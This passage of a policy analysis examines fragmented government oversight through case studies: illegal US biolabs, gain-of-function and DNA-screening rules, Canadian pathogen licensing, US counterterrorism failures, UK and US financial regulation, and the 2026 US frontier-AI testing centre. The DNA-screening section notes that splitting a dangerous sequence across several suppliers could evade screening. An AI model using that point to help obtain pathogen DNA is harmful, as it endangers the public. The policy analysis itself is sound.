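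Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, said that officials had known about ties to Las Vegas during the earlier investigation, according to ABC30's *Illegal Reedley biolab connected to lab found at Las Vegas home*. It is unclear why more than two years passed before anyone searched the homes. One agency may have failed to pass the information to another, or the information may have been too vague to justify a warrant.

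The authorities handled the second discovery better in at least one respect, because this time they kept and tested evidence. The FBI recovered 1,266 samples. A laboratory tested 15 of them and found influenza A and B, according to *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a presentation by the Southern Nevada Counter Terrorism Center. Las Vegas police then asked for the samples back, and local authorities planned to test more of them. The FBI said in March that many materials had deteriorated too badly to identify with certainty.

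Staff from federal, state and local agencies work together at the Nevada centre, and its presentation calls this arrangement critical to the outcome. The centre is assessing its own work, but the claim is believable given the contrast with Reedley, where local officials had struggled to get a federal agency on the phone. The presentation also lists a lack of clear authority to regulate or investigate such laboratories, a legal gap that better cooperation had not filled.

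Kiley (2026), in *Illegal Bio Lab in Las Vegas*, a speech to the House of Representatives, urged Congress to pass a bill he had introduced with Costa and another member from California. To deal with both problems, the bill would require sellers of highly dangerous pathogens to keep records of each buyer's identity and intended use for at least three years, and would create a federal team as the single point of contact for local governments that find a suspicious laboratory. Congress had not passed the bill when Kiley spoke in February, three years after Harper found the warehouse, and Howell was still urging Congress to pass it in March.

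A jury has since convicted Zhu on 12 counts, including conspiracy, fraud and lying to the FDA. Sentencing is due on December 14, 2026, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). The government could punish him under existing law, but mainly for what he sold and what he told investigators. Prosecutors might have had far fewer grounds to charge an honest operator who had the same freezers.

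### Research rules that follow federal money

Some experiments make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread more easily between mammals. Scientists may do this to learn which natural strains to watch for, but an accident could start an outbreak. The US government has mostly regulated such work by attaching conditions to research grants. Funding agencies can do this quickly because they don't need a new law, but the conditions don't cover laboratories that don't need the money. Howell estimates that the private sector carries out roughly a quarter of American research on pathogens.

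The Biden administration issued a stricter policy in 2024, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. Under it, the agency funding a risky project would also have reviewed the plan for making it safe, a milder version of Defra's conflict of interest at Pirbright. The day before the policy was to take effect, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

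The replacement was more than ten months late. The office approved it on July 20, 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and the White House released it eight days later. Universities that had prepared for one set of rules waited more than 14 months for the next. A single White House office was responsible for producing the replacement, so unclear leadership does not obviously explain the delay.

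The new policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways, and for some research abroad. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones focus on an experiment's possible consequences. This should catch dangerous experiments on organisms nobody thought to list. It also makes compliance harder for researchers and reviewers, because judging how an experiment might turn out is more difficult than looking up a name on a list.

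The policy also calls for monitoring how AI might assist hazardous biological work, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports. The cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409 does not cover that danger.

The new policy applies across the government, so funding agencies have less room to set conflicting rules. But its main sanction is still the loss of federal money, which doesn't affect a company that has never taken any, however well the agencies coordinate.

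Trump addressed this weakness in Executive Order 14292, which called for a strategy to govern, limit and track certain research conducted without federal funding, according to Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*. He also asked for a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in legal authority. The executive branch can write a strategy on its own, but it would need a statute to make every private laboratory apply for a licence.

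### Screening orders for DNA

Companies can make DNA from a sequence a customer sends them, so researchers do not have to obtain the original organism. This also gives the companies a chance to stop someone who wants to build a dangerous virus. A careful company compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it.

The Biden administration's 2024 screening framework required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screened their orders. This gave companies that wanted those customers a good reason to screen, but unscreened sales to private customers remained legal.

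Screening by several companies does not provide the kind of redundancy that Landau defended. A customer could split a dangerous sequence into four parts and order each from a different company. No company would see the whole sequence, and each fragment might look harmless. The checks would back each other up only if the companies could compare orders, which raises problems of commercial secrecy and customer privacy.

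Executive Order 14292 also required the White House science office to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days, but that deadline passed in August 2025 without a new version. The July 2026 policy replaced the rules on risky research, but it does not by itself require every DNA manufacturer to screen its customers.

### A proposed coordination office

In April 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up, proposed a National Biotechnology Coordination Office. The office would be in the Executive Office of the President, and its director would align the work of the many agencies that fund, use or regulate biotechnology. The commission was concerned mainly with competition from China and with rules that slowed American companies, though it also covered security.

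As a central coordinator, such an office could have asked why neither the CDC nor the FBI was testing Reedley's vials, and pressed the science office to finish the screening framework. It would have had more trouble with Zhu's purchases, because a coordinator can only coordinate how agencies use the powers they already have.

Howell suggests two stronger arrangements. The health department could supervise private pathogen research, since it already helps run the select agent programme. Or Congress could create an independent biosafety agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The first would probably be quicker, but the department would be regulating a field in which it also pays for research and runs laboratories. An independent agency would avoid that conflict, if Congress also gave it authority over private work.

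### Canada's licensing law

Canada closed much of the jurisdictional gap with one statute, the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, which Parliament passed in 2009. The Act's licensing system came fully into force in December 2015. Anyone who works with a regulated human pathogen needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, whether a government, a university or a private investor funds the work. The law covers moderate-risk organisms such as salmonella as well as the deadliest viruses. Inspectors can enter laboratories, and licence holders must report accidental infections.

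If Zhu had set up the same operation in Canada, keeping unlicensed cultures of many of the organisms named on his labels would have been an offence, and officials would not have needed to prove that he was building a weapon or selling fake tests. But the licence requirement does not cover uncultured patient samples, and the CDC thought that Reedley's tuberculosis and coronavirus vials were probably such samples. Officials also can't use licensing to find a laboratory whose owner never applies, so they might still have needed someone to notice the hose.

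The Canadian system has its own conflict of interest. The Public Health Agency issues the licences and also runs the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, which handles Ebola and other highly dangerous viruses. An agency that licenses its own laboratory has much the same incentive to be lenient that Defra had at Pirbright, and a law that covers every laboratory in the country does not remove it. In 2019 the laboratory removed two scientists over security concerns, and the agency dismissed them in January 2021. The case concerned their undisclosed links with Chinese institutions more than laboratory safety, so it does not show that the agency regulated itself too leniently.

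## Which coordination structures closed gaps?

Canada dealt with much of its gap in laboratory oversight by passing a licensing law. Governments often try something milder first, such as a written agreement or a committee, and leave each agency's powers as they were. Comparing these repairs fairly requires one test for all of them. A structure closed a gap if it meets four conditions:

- Someone identified the gap before the repair.
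- The repair gave a particular agency or official the duty to fill it.
- A comparable event happened later, and that agency or official handled it.
- An outside auditor agrees.

Someone must identify the gap in advance, or a government could claim credit for whatever happened to go well. An outside audit is necessary because agencies have an interest in praising their own reforms. Many repairs do not yet qualify because no later event has tested them. Routine work is tested soonest, since an agency that used to inspect its own laboratories faces a new test at the next inspection.

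A long period without a disaster is weak evidence that a reform worked. If a certain kind of accident happens once every 20 years on average, the chance of ten years without one is about 61% if the reform does nothing and about 78% if it halves the risk. Ten quiet years are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely after the useful reform as after the useless one. It would take about 60 years for the chance of having no accidents under a useless reform to fall to 5%.

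### Agreements, councils and joint rules

A written agreement records which agency will do what. It suits cases like boating equipment, where two agencies only had to settle which of them would act. But neither agency can easily force the other to comply, and the agreement helps little in situations its drafters did not foresee.

In a coordinating council, agencies meet regularly to compare what they know. Each agency keeps its own powers, so a council can help them notice dangers without getting any of them to act. Members may also settle for vague conclusions because nobody will object to those.

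Joint rulemaking, as in China's generative AI rules, spares companies from conflicting requirements, but the agencies have to agree on a single text, so the slowest one can delay the rule. In July 2010 the US Congress told financial regulators to restrict banks' trading on their own account, and the five agencies responsible did not finish the rule until December 2013. Each agency may also interpret the shared text differently when enforcing it.

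### Coordinators and lead agencies

A central coordinator can ask agencies why nobody is dealing with a problem, but asking may achieve little if the coordinator controls nothing the agencies need, as with the US National Cyber Director and duplicate reporting rules. A coordinator that controls budgets could pay an agency to take on a neglected task, but would still lack a regulator's power to give orders to a company. Both kinds of coordinator also lose influence if the president stops backing them.

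A lead agency is accountable for a result that several agencies contribute to, so it has less excuse to wait for the others. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023), a guide to collaboration, notes that a single leader can speed up decisions, while shared leadership can win more support from the agencies involved. Choosing the wrong lead agency can undo the benefit, as the Transportation Security Administration's neglect of pipelines showed.

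### Reporting channels, inspectors and mergers

A single reporting channel sends every warning to one office, so there are fewer handoffs where a warning can get lost. However, if that office overlooks a report, there may be no copy elsewhere. The office also needs enough staff to read what arrives and a duty to pass it on.

An independent inspector, such as the Health and Safety Executive at Pirbright, removes an agency's conflict of interest but still needs specialist staff and legal authority.

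Consolidation puts duties and staff under one chief, who can settle disputes that used to be between agencies. The old divisions may survive between departments of the new agency, and merging takes time and attention. A merged agency can also have so many goals that it neglects some of them, as happened in British financial regulation.

### The joint centre after September 11

The 9/11 Commission also found that it was unclear who was in charge of US intelligence as a whole. In 2004, Congress responded with a law that created a director of national intelligence. The law also gave a joint centre, the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), the main responsibility for bringing together the government's intelligence on terrorism. Staff from several agencies work there, with access to both intelligence and law enforcement databases.

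On December 25, 2009, a Nigerian man named Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner as it descended towards Detroit, but the bomb failed to go off properly. His father had warned American officials in Nigeria about him, and embassy staff had recommended putting him on the No Fly List. CIA headquarters and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) decided that the evidence against him was too weak.

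The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure, many of them inside a single agency. For example, the CIA did not send out one key report until after the attack, and an FBI analyst could not open relevant files because her computer profile was misconfigured. A White House review also blamed a failure to combine the available intelligence into a coherent story.

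The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) had the duty and the access that the 2004 law was meant to provide, but it had not organised itself to use them. Its watchlisting office processed the names it received without looking for more evidence. The NCTC told the committee that no agency had sole responsibility for connecting the reports. Two senators on the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, saw this as essentially the problem the 9/11 Commission had found.

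Duplication did not help either. Chambliss and Burr pointed out that both the CIA and the NCTC had all the relevant reports, so either could have made the connection. The two agencies' errors were probably correlated, because counterterrorism analysts at the CIA, the NSA and the NCTC were all concentrating on possible attacks in Yemen. The committee acknowledged that the connection was easier to see in hindsight, since these reports were among thousands and other threats had seemed more urgent.

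The new director's authority was also limited. The director prepares the main intelligence budget, but the 2004 law capped how much money the director could move out of an agency without its department's consent. Most of the agencies remained inside other departments, especially Defense. In 2009 the director, Dennis Blair, claimed the right to choose his own representatives abroad, a role that normally went to the CIA's station chiefs. The CIA resisted, and the White House sided with it.

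After the airliner plot, the NCTC set up teams to pursue leads that other analysts might drop. A later case suggests that agencies were sharing information better, but that it could still fail to pass between people working together. Russia warned the FBI in 2011 about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who bombed the Boston Marathon with his brother in April 2013. Four inspectors general found that the agencies had generally shared information and followed their procedures. But the inspectors general could not establish whether a customs officer on the FBI's joint task force in Boston had told the agent on the case about Tsarnaev's 2012 trip to Russia.

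### Northern Rock and Britain's three authorities

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was formed by merging several regulators. It regulated everything from global investment banks to the smallest high-street financial advisers. It shared responsibility for financial stability with the Bank of England and the Treasury, and a written agreement in March 2006 set out how the three would co-operate.

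Exercises that began in 2004 had shown the UK authorities a serious gap in their planning. They needed to do more work on how to deal with an insolvent firm whose failure could spread, and on who would do it. *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (National Audit Office, 2009) reports that the Treasury did not consider this work a priority while the economy was doing well.

Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, relied heavily on borrowing from other banks. When those banks cut back their lending in August 2007, it began to run out of money. News of its emergency support broke on September 13 and set off the first run on a British bank since Victorian times, according to the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*. Customers withdrew £4.6 billion within a few days. The Treasury ended the run by guaranteeing deposits, but it had no legal power to take over the bank. Ordinary insolvency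 would have locked customers out of their savings for months.

UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) recounts that the Treasury left the search for a buyer to Northern Rock's directors even as the public money at risk grew. The government finally nationalised the bank on February 22, 2008, under an emergency law that Parliament had just passed.

The Treasury Committee held the bank's directors mainly responsible and found that the FSA had failed in its duty as regulator. It also criticised the three-way arrangement for lacking clear leadership, but advised against dismantling it. Instead, the committee wanted a single authority outside the FSA to have new powers over failing banks.

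Bradford & Bingley, which got into difficulty in September 2008, is an unusually good comparison because the same three authorities were still in charge. This time the Treasury already had the power to nationalise a failing bank or transfer it to another owner, and it acted quickly. The National Audit Office called the availability of these powers crucial, but it also credited the authorities' recent experience and their monitoring of the bank. The authorities had not merged, so a merger cannot explain the improvement.

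A new UK government decided to replace the three-way arrangement anyway. Ministers argued in *A new approach to financial regulation* (2010) that no institution had both the responsibility and the power to deal with risks to the whole financial system. Senior officials at the FSA and the Bank had called this "underlap", the term Gersen also uses. Earlier attempts to fill the gap had given the Bank and the FSA formal duties to protect stability without suitable powers. Ministers were criticising their predecessors' design, but the committee's finding about leadership supports part of their case.

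The UK's financial reform split the two jobs of the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The Bank of England took over supervision of banks' financial soundness, and a separate regulator became responsible for how firms treat their customers. Ministers thought the FSA had found it hard to combine the two jobs, and that consumers had suffered. A new committee at the Bank gained the power to require regulators to act on risks to the whole financial system. In 2012 the government also gave the Treasury a targeted power, because the financial crisis had left no satisfactory answer to the question "who is in charge?".

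The British arm of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tested the new system in March 2023. On Friday, March 10, the Bank of England said it intended to put SVB UK into insolvency (*Silicon Valley Bank UK*, 2023, an exchange between the chancellor and MPs). By 7am on Monday the Bank had transferred it to HSBC. Customers kept access to all their deposits, and the rescue used no public funds, according to the Bank's *Report under section 79A of the Banking Act 2009*.

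That is the Bank's account of its own work. SVB UK was also much smaller than Northern Rock and had a willing buyer, and the transfer powers came from a 2009 law that predates the merger. The episode is therefore better evidence for giving an authority powers over failing banks than for combining regulators.

### America's financial stability council

In 2010, Congress responded to the financial crisis by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council to identify threats to the financial system and respond to them. The Treasury secretary chairs the council, which has 15 members, ten of whom can vote.

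If the Financial Stability Oversight Council finds a threat, it can recommend action to an agency that has authority, or to Congress if no agency does, but it is not itself a regulator. In 15 years it used its formal procedure for recommending reforms to agencies only once, for money market funds in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025).

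The Financial Stability Oversight Council has more power over individual companies. By a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, it can put a large financial firm that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It did this to four firms in 2013 and 2014. A court overturned one of these decisions in 2016, and the council had reversed the other three by October 2018.

The council's ordinary recommendations are often vague. GAO's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023) examined 164 recommendations on six areas of risk and found that 55% didn't say who should carry them out and only 7% gave a specific date. Council staff replied that the agencies help write the recommendations, so they know which ones apply to them.

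Rising interest rates, which reduce the value of bonds banks already own, tested the council. From June 2022 to January 2023, its members and committees discussed the risk at 12 meetings. In its 2022 annual report, the council recommended that supervisors ensure banks managed the risk soundly. Three American banks failed between March and May 2023. In preliminary work on two of them, GAO found risky business strategies and weak risk management.

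The council noticed the danger and warned the agencies that could act, which is better than having nobody look at the whole system, but the banks still failed. GAO had pointed out in 2016 that the council could recommend but not compel action on broad risks, and it asked Congress to consider matching the council's powers to its mission. Binding powers might not have saved these banks, though, because their supervisors already had authority over them. The council would have had to be more willing to use its powers than the supervisors were.

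Money is not an obvious explanation, because a levy on large banks funds the council and its research office, which had 36 and 162 full-time equivalent staff respectively in fiscal year 2024. But according to the Congressional Research Service, both staffing and the council's interest in particular risks have risen and fallen with changes of administration.

### GAO's practices for collaboration

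GAO recommends eight practices to agencies that need to work together:

- define common outcomes;
- ensure accountability;
- bridge organisational cultures;
- identify leaders and sustain leadership;
- clarify roles and responsibilities;
- include relevant participants;
- make use of resources and information;
- write down agreements and update them.

Some of this advice addresses the incentives that lead agencies to neglect shared work. For instance, when the Agriculture Department was taking over an animal disease laboratory from Homeland Security, it included the transfer in the performance standards of the leaders and staff responsible, which gave them a personal reason to make it succeed.

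GAO tested the practices by reviewing research and interviewing nine specialists and six senior officials who had led joint work. It illustrated them with examples from its own earlier reports. This is a reasonable way to collect professional experience, but GAO did not compare the results of agencies that followed the practices with those of agencies that did not. Some of those reports had applied a previous version of the list, so they are not independent evidence that the practices work.

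Keeping joint work going is difficult even with named leaders. Since 2012, US administrations have set goals that cut across agencies and published progress reports. Former officials and outside specialists told GAO that the goals often clarified who was responsible, but that leaders' engagement varied and staff and money were limited (*Government Performance Management*, 2026). GAO did not independently check these views.

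### The cases side by side

The table includes the cyber and biological repairs and those in intelligence and finance. "Unclear" means the record does not list funding for that repair separately.

| Structure | Case | New legal power | New money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written agreement | Boating equipment, US | No | None reported | Duty settled; no later test on record |
| Written agreement | Three financial authorities, UK, 2006 | No | None reported | Failed in the Northern Rock run |
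| Same three authorities, new law | Bradford & Bingley, UK, 2008 | Yes | Unclear | Closed the gap, with an outside audit |
| Coordinating council | Financial Stability Oversight Council, US | Yes, over some firms | Yes | Notices risks; cannot compel action on most |
| Joint rulemaking | Generative AI, China | Yes | Unclear | Shared rules, separate enforcement |
| Coordinator without budget control | National Cyber Director, US | Limited | Yes | Clearer leadership; duplicate rules remain |
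| Coordinator with some budget control | Director of national intelligence, US | Yes | Yes | Limited authority over agencies |
| Lead agency | Pipelines after the Colonial attack, US | No; used existing power | Some, for staff | Gap narrowed |
| Lead agency | Telecom networks after Salt Typhoon, US | No | None reported | Gap reopened after ten months |
| Lead agency | Laboratory licensing, Canada | Yes | Unclear | Law covers private laboratories; may miss hidden ones |
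| Joint centre | National Counterterrorism Center, US | Yes | Yes | Failed in 2009; sharing was better by 2013 |
| Joint centre | Las Vegas laboratory, US | No | Unclear | Evidence kept and tested; legal gap remains |
| Single reporting channel | Cyber incidents, US | Yes, but rule unfinished | Requested | Gap remains |
| Independent inspector | Pirbright, UK | Moved between agencies | Unclear | Conflict of interest removed; effect on accidents unknown |
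| Agencies inspect each other | Select agent laboratories, US | No | Unclear | Ended self-inspection, with an outside audit |
| Consolidation | National Cyber Security Centre, UK | No | Yes | Clearer advice; weak defences remain |
| Consolidation | CISA, US | Yes, in later laws | Unclear | Higher standing; some partners still confused |
| Merger and split | Bank supervision, UK | Yes | Unclear | SVB UK handled, by the Bank's own account |

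Only Bradford & Bingley and the select agent laboratories clearly meet all four conditions, and the laboratory reform solved a narrow problem. In both cases auditors could describe the gap precisely, and a particular body had to act and had the necessary power in advance. The Treasury needed a new law to get that power, while the two laboratory regulators could already inspect each other's sites.

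Several partial successes share some features. Pipeline security improved once the responsible agency issued binding orders, and Pirbright gained an inspector with a team of specialists. The type of structure is a weaker guide to success, because written agreements and joint centres appear among both the better and the worse results.

Eighteen cases are too few to rank the structures, and most are included because something had gone badly wrong. After an unusually bad year, the next few are likely to be better even if a reform achieves nothing. Governments also tend to change several things at once, as they did at Pirbright and with Britain's cyber centre, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. Even the officials who dealt with Bradford & Bingley had both a new law and another year of experience.

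## Is fragmentation the cause, or are missing law, money and political will?

In 2026 many US agencies shared the oversight of frontier AI. The country also had no law on releasing models, a small testing centre, a president who disliked regulation, and technology executives who could reach him by phone. Any of these might have weakened oversight even under a single agency, so it is hard to tell how much fragmentation contributed to oversight failures.

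### Four rival explanations

Another possible explanation is that no agency has statutory authority over the release of a model. In that case, a company could ignore the agencies even if they shared all their information and agreed on what to do, and officials who wanted to stop a release would have to use laws written for other purposes. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test and perhaps license advanced models. Britain's experience fits this explanation, because its testing institute has a clear role but can't delay a release.

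A lack of money would have different effects. The testing centre would decline to test some models, finish its reviews late or miss dangers that a larger team would find. A larger budget would improve its work even if no one reorganised the agencies around it.

If oversight is weak because leaders chose not to regulate, we would expect the decisive orders to come from the president or his closest aides, and agencies to hold back even where they have power. We would also expect the agencies to act once leaders changed their minds, even if they were still divided.

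Evidence of company influence would be decisions that changed soon after executives or their allies spoke to officials. This influence is difficult to distinguish from a president's own preferences, since lobbying works best on someone who already partly agrees. The most useful cases are those where the companies and the president wanted different things, or where the companies disagreed with each other.

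If fragmentation were the cause, offices would work against each other, or one would lack information that another had. Putting them under one head would then solve the problem without new laws, money or leaders.

### The testing centre's money and staff

The best estimate of CAISSI's annual budget is $10 million to $11 million. ABC News gives $10 million, which matches the congressional spending agreement for fiscal 2026, quoted by Federal Budget IQ as providing "up to $10,000,000". *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's funding at $11.0 million, perhaps because NIST adds some money of its own. Gold's figure of less than $15 million is consistent with either.

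Gold counts roughly 30 staff at the American centre and three times as many at its British counterpart. ABC News reports that the British budget is about eight times as large, which would make it around $80 million. That would be about $900,000 per employee, compared with $350,000 at the American centre. The British institute can therefore spend much more on computing power and outside specialists, such as the security firm that helped it build its hardest hacking test.

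The centre's small budget is weak evidence that the administration deliberately underfunded it. According to Gates and Szakal, NIST requested $28.0 million for the centre for fiscal 2027 while proposing to cut its own laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in July that the centre needed more resources, partly because the experts it wants can earn far more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* also reports that the centre received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, is sponsoring a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year, and thinks it will eventually need about $100 million.

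By contrast, the administration wants to cut funding for CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for the classified cyber benchmark. The latest budget proposal would cut it by a further $700 million, according to the Brennan Center. That is about 40 times the increase NIST requested for the testing centre.

### Directors, publications and independence

The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, announced her departure in February 2025, when NIST also had no permanent director (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Democratic congressman Ro Khanna's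 letter to the Commerce secretary (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has run both NIST and the centre since then. In the summer, Commerce said it might name a permanent director within weeks (Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*), but it had not done so by early November.

In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, links the decision to growing fears that people could misuse advanced models for cyber attacks or biological weapons.

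The centre's halt in publishing research, which ABC News reported in November, was not complete. On July 23 the centre and its British counterpart released an assessment of a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the assessment's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. In late November the centre asked for public comments on NIST's draft on evaluation methods, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

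Some topics still seem to have disappeared from the centre's reports. Under Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, the centre was to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, but Khanna complained that its latest reports left these subjects out.

Meanwhile, it has become harder to tell who controls the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, cites a White House official who attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

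In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. The centre still formally belongs to Commerce, so an employee with an alarming test result might be unsure whether to take it first to Raman, Lutnick or the White House.

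### Five failures, one by one

We can test each of the main failures of 2026 the same way, by asking whether a single agency with the same law, money and leaders would have done better.

Fragmentation probably explains the deleted announcement in May. The centre had been following its instructions. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect directives from the Commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan. If one agency had been responsible for both the agreements and the planned executive order, its staff would probably have found any conflict between them before publishing. The harm was small, though, since testing apparently continued.

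A single agency would probably not have saved the order that Trump declined to sign on May 21. The White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. Frazier (2026) reports in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that neither Cairncross nor Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent knew about the cancellation in advance. The head of a single AI agency could easily have been uninformed too.

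The cancellation is the strongest evidence for the two political explanations. One person familiar with the decision said Trump "just hates regulation", according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and the investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, all spoke to Trump between the evening before the cancellation and that morning. Sacks dropped his opposition after officials cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30, according to the Brennan Center.

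AI companies did not all take the same position, however. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the voluntary system. A few people's access to the president explains the outcome better than the interests of AI companies in general.

Divided responsibility may even have helped produce the order. Frazier cites reports that Bessent pushed for it because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect the financial system and critical infrastructure. If Cairncross had been the only official responsible, his hesitation might have prevented the order. Landau defended overlap because it provides this kind of backup.

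The withdrawal of Anthropic's models on June 12 is harder to classify. Amazon's warning went to the Treasury, which does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). It still reached Commerce, and Lutnick acted on it quickly.

The testing centre and the export-control office were already in the same department, so merging agencies would not obviously have improved the evaluation before the decision. A single agency might have checked Amazon's finding more thoroughly, but Lutnick could have asked his own testers to do so. A merged agency would also have worked under the same law, which let Commerce restrict foreigners' access but not require, for example, a two-week pause while engineers fixed the safeguards.

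Officials may have stopped the centre from publishing its evaluations because of a dispute over whose job the work was, a concern for secrecy, or both. Gizmodo reports that some officials thought the executive order gave the centre's work to a new group, and one of the people who stopped the reports ran a different office. If a single agency had been responsible, no rival could have stopped it from publishing. But the officials who stopped the reports might have done so anyway, for fear of helping attackers. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, accepted the security concerns but still asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible, alongside the NSA's classified work.

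The September pact would probably have been just as weak under a single agency, because Trump chose self-regulation. His administration could have given the job of monitoring the companies to the testing centre, the new Super Intelligence Force or another existing body. Without new legal powers, that body would have depended on the companies for information, but it could at least have reported when they refused to provide it.

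| Failure | Would a single agency have done better? | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted announcement | Probably | Conflicting plans |
| Cancelled order | Probably not | Presidential choice, with lobbying by a few people |
| Abrupt withdrawal of models | Perhaps, with better checks | Weak evaluation and a poorly fitting law |
| Unpublished evaluations | Perhaps | Turf or secrecy |
| Pact without stated monitoring | Probably not | Presidential choice and no assigned duty |

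Fragmentation is the best explanation for only one of the five cases, and that one did the least harm. A different judge could reasonably rate the withdrawal or the unpublished evaluations one step higher or lower. The sources may also exaggerate the role of turf disputes, because much of the reporting relies on anonymous officials, and people in a dispute are more likely to tell journalists about their rivals than about a missing statute.

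None of the five failures happened because the testing centre ran out of money or staff, but that doesn't show that its budget was adequate. Outsiders can easily see a cancelled ceremony, but they may not know when a small team misses a dangerous ability, especially if the team cannot publish its results.

### Does fragmentation feed the other causes?

Defenders of the fragmentation explanation could object that this test holds law, money and leadership fixed, and so assumes that fragmentation does not affect them. A centre without a clear owner may have no senior official to fight for its budget, and Congress may hesitate to give legal duties to an office that could soon move to another department.

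Members of Congress had many officials to write to. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter on access to AI models went to six: the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, Kratsios and Cairncross. Budd addressed his letter to two officials and copied it to five others. But having one person to ask does not guarantee an answer. The Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of Representative Zoe Lofgren's oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026).

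The centre's budget does little to support the objection. The $10 million a year dates from fiscal 2024, before the 2026 dispute over who should test models, so the dispute cannot have caused the original shortage. The House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill in June 2026, while officials were still fighting over the centre's role. Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported raising the amount to $100 million.

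Britain offers a partial comparison. Transformer describes the AI Security Institute as the British government's primary office for overseeing frontier models. Having a lead office may have helped secure funding for this work, although greater government concern about AI safety might explain both the office and the funding. Having a lead office has not been enough to produce a law that compels developers to cooperate.

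A lack of political will could also cause fragmentation, if leaders keep duties divided so that nobody can force them to act. Executive Order 14409 is consistent with this, since it named no lead agency for the benchmark or the framework. According to Gold, administration officials say several agencies should share the work because AI affects many industries. That may be their real reason, and there is no direct evidence that anyone divided the work to block action.

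The plan to move the centre's senior officials also fits poorly with a strategy of keeping duties apart, because it would bring testing closer to decision-makers. It would not give the testers any new power over companies. An administration might make this move if it wanted to control the centre's work while remaining free to regulate or not.

Frazier's account of the National Cyber Director suggests how the causes can reinforce each other. The office has few powers of its own, so its influence depends on having the president's confidence. A president who settles disputes quickly can make a divided system work reasonably well, but otherwise each agency can pursue its own plan, as Commerce and the White House did in May. The harm from fragmentation therefore depends partly on leadership, so the two can't be assigned separate shares of the blame.

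Presidential choice is also hard to separate from company influence in the cancelled order, because Trump and the people who lobbied him wanted much the same thing. The June interventions are clearer evidence, because the administration restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models over both companies' objections. OpenAI also called for a stronger testing centre just before officials stopped the centre's reports. Companies could influence the administration, but even the largest developers did not reliably get their way.

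The evidence that missing law is the cause is strongest for the power to hold back a release, because reorganisation, funding and well-meaning officials would not create that power on their own. Missing law explains less about the deleted notice or the halt in publications, since officials needed no new law to let the centre publish.

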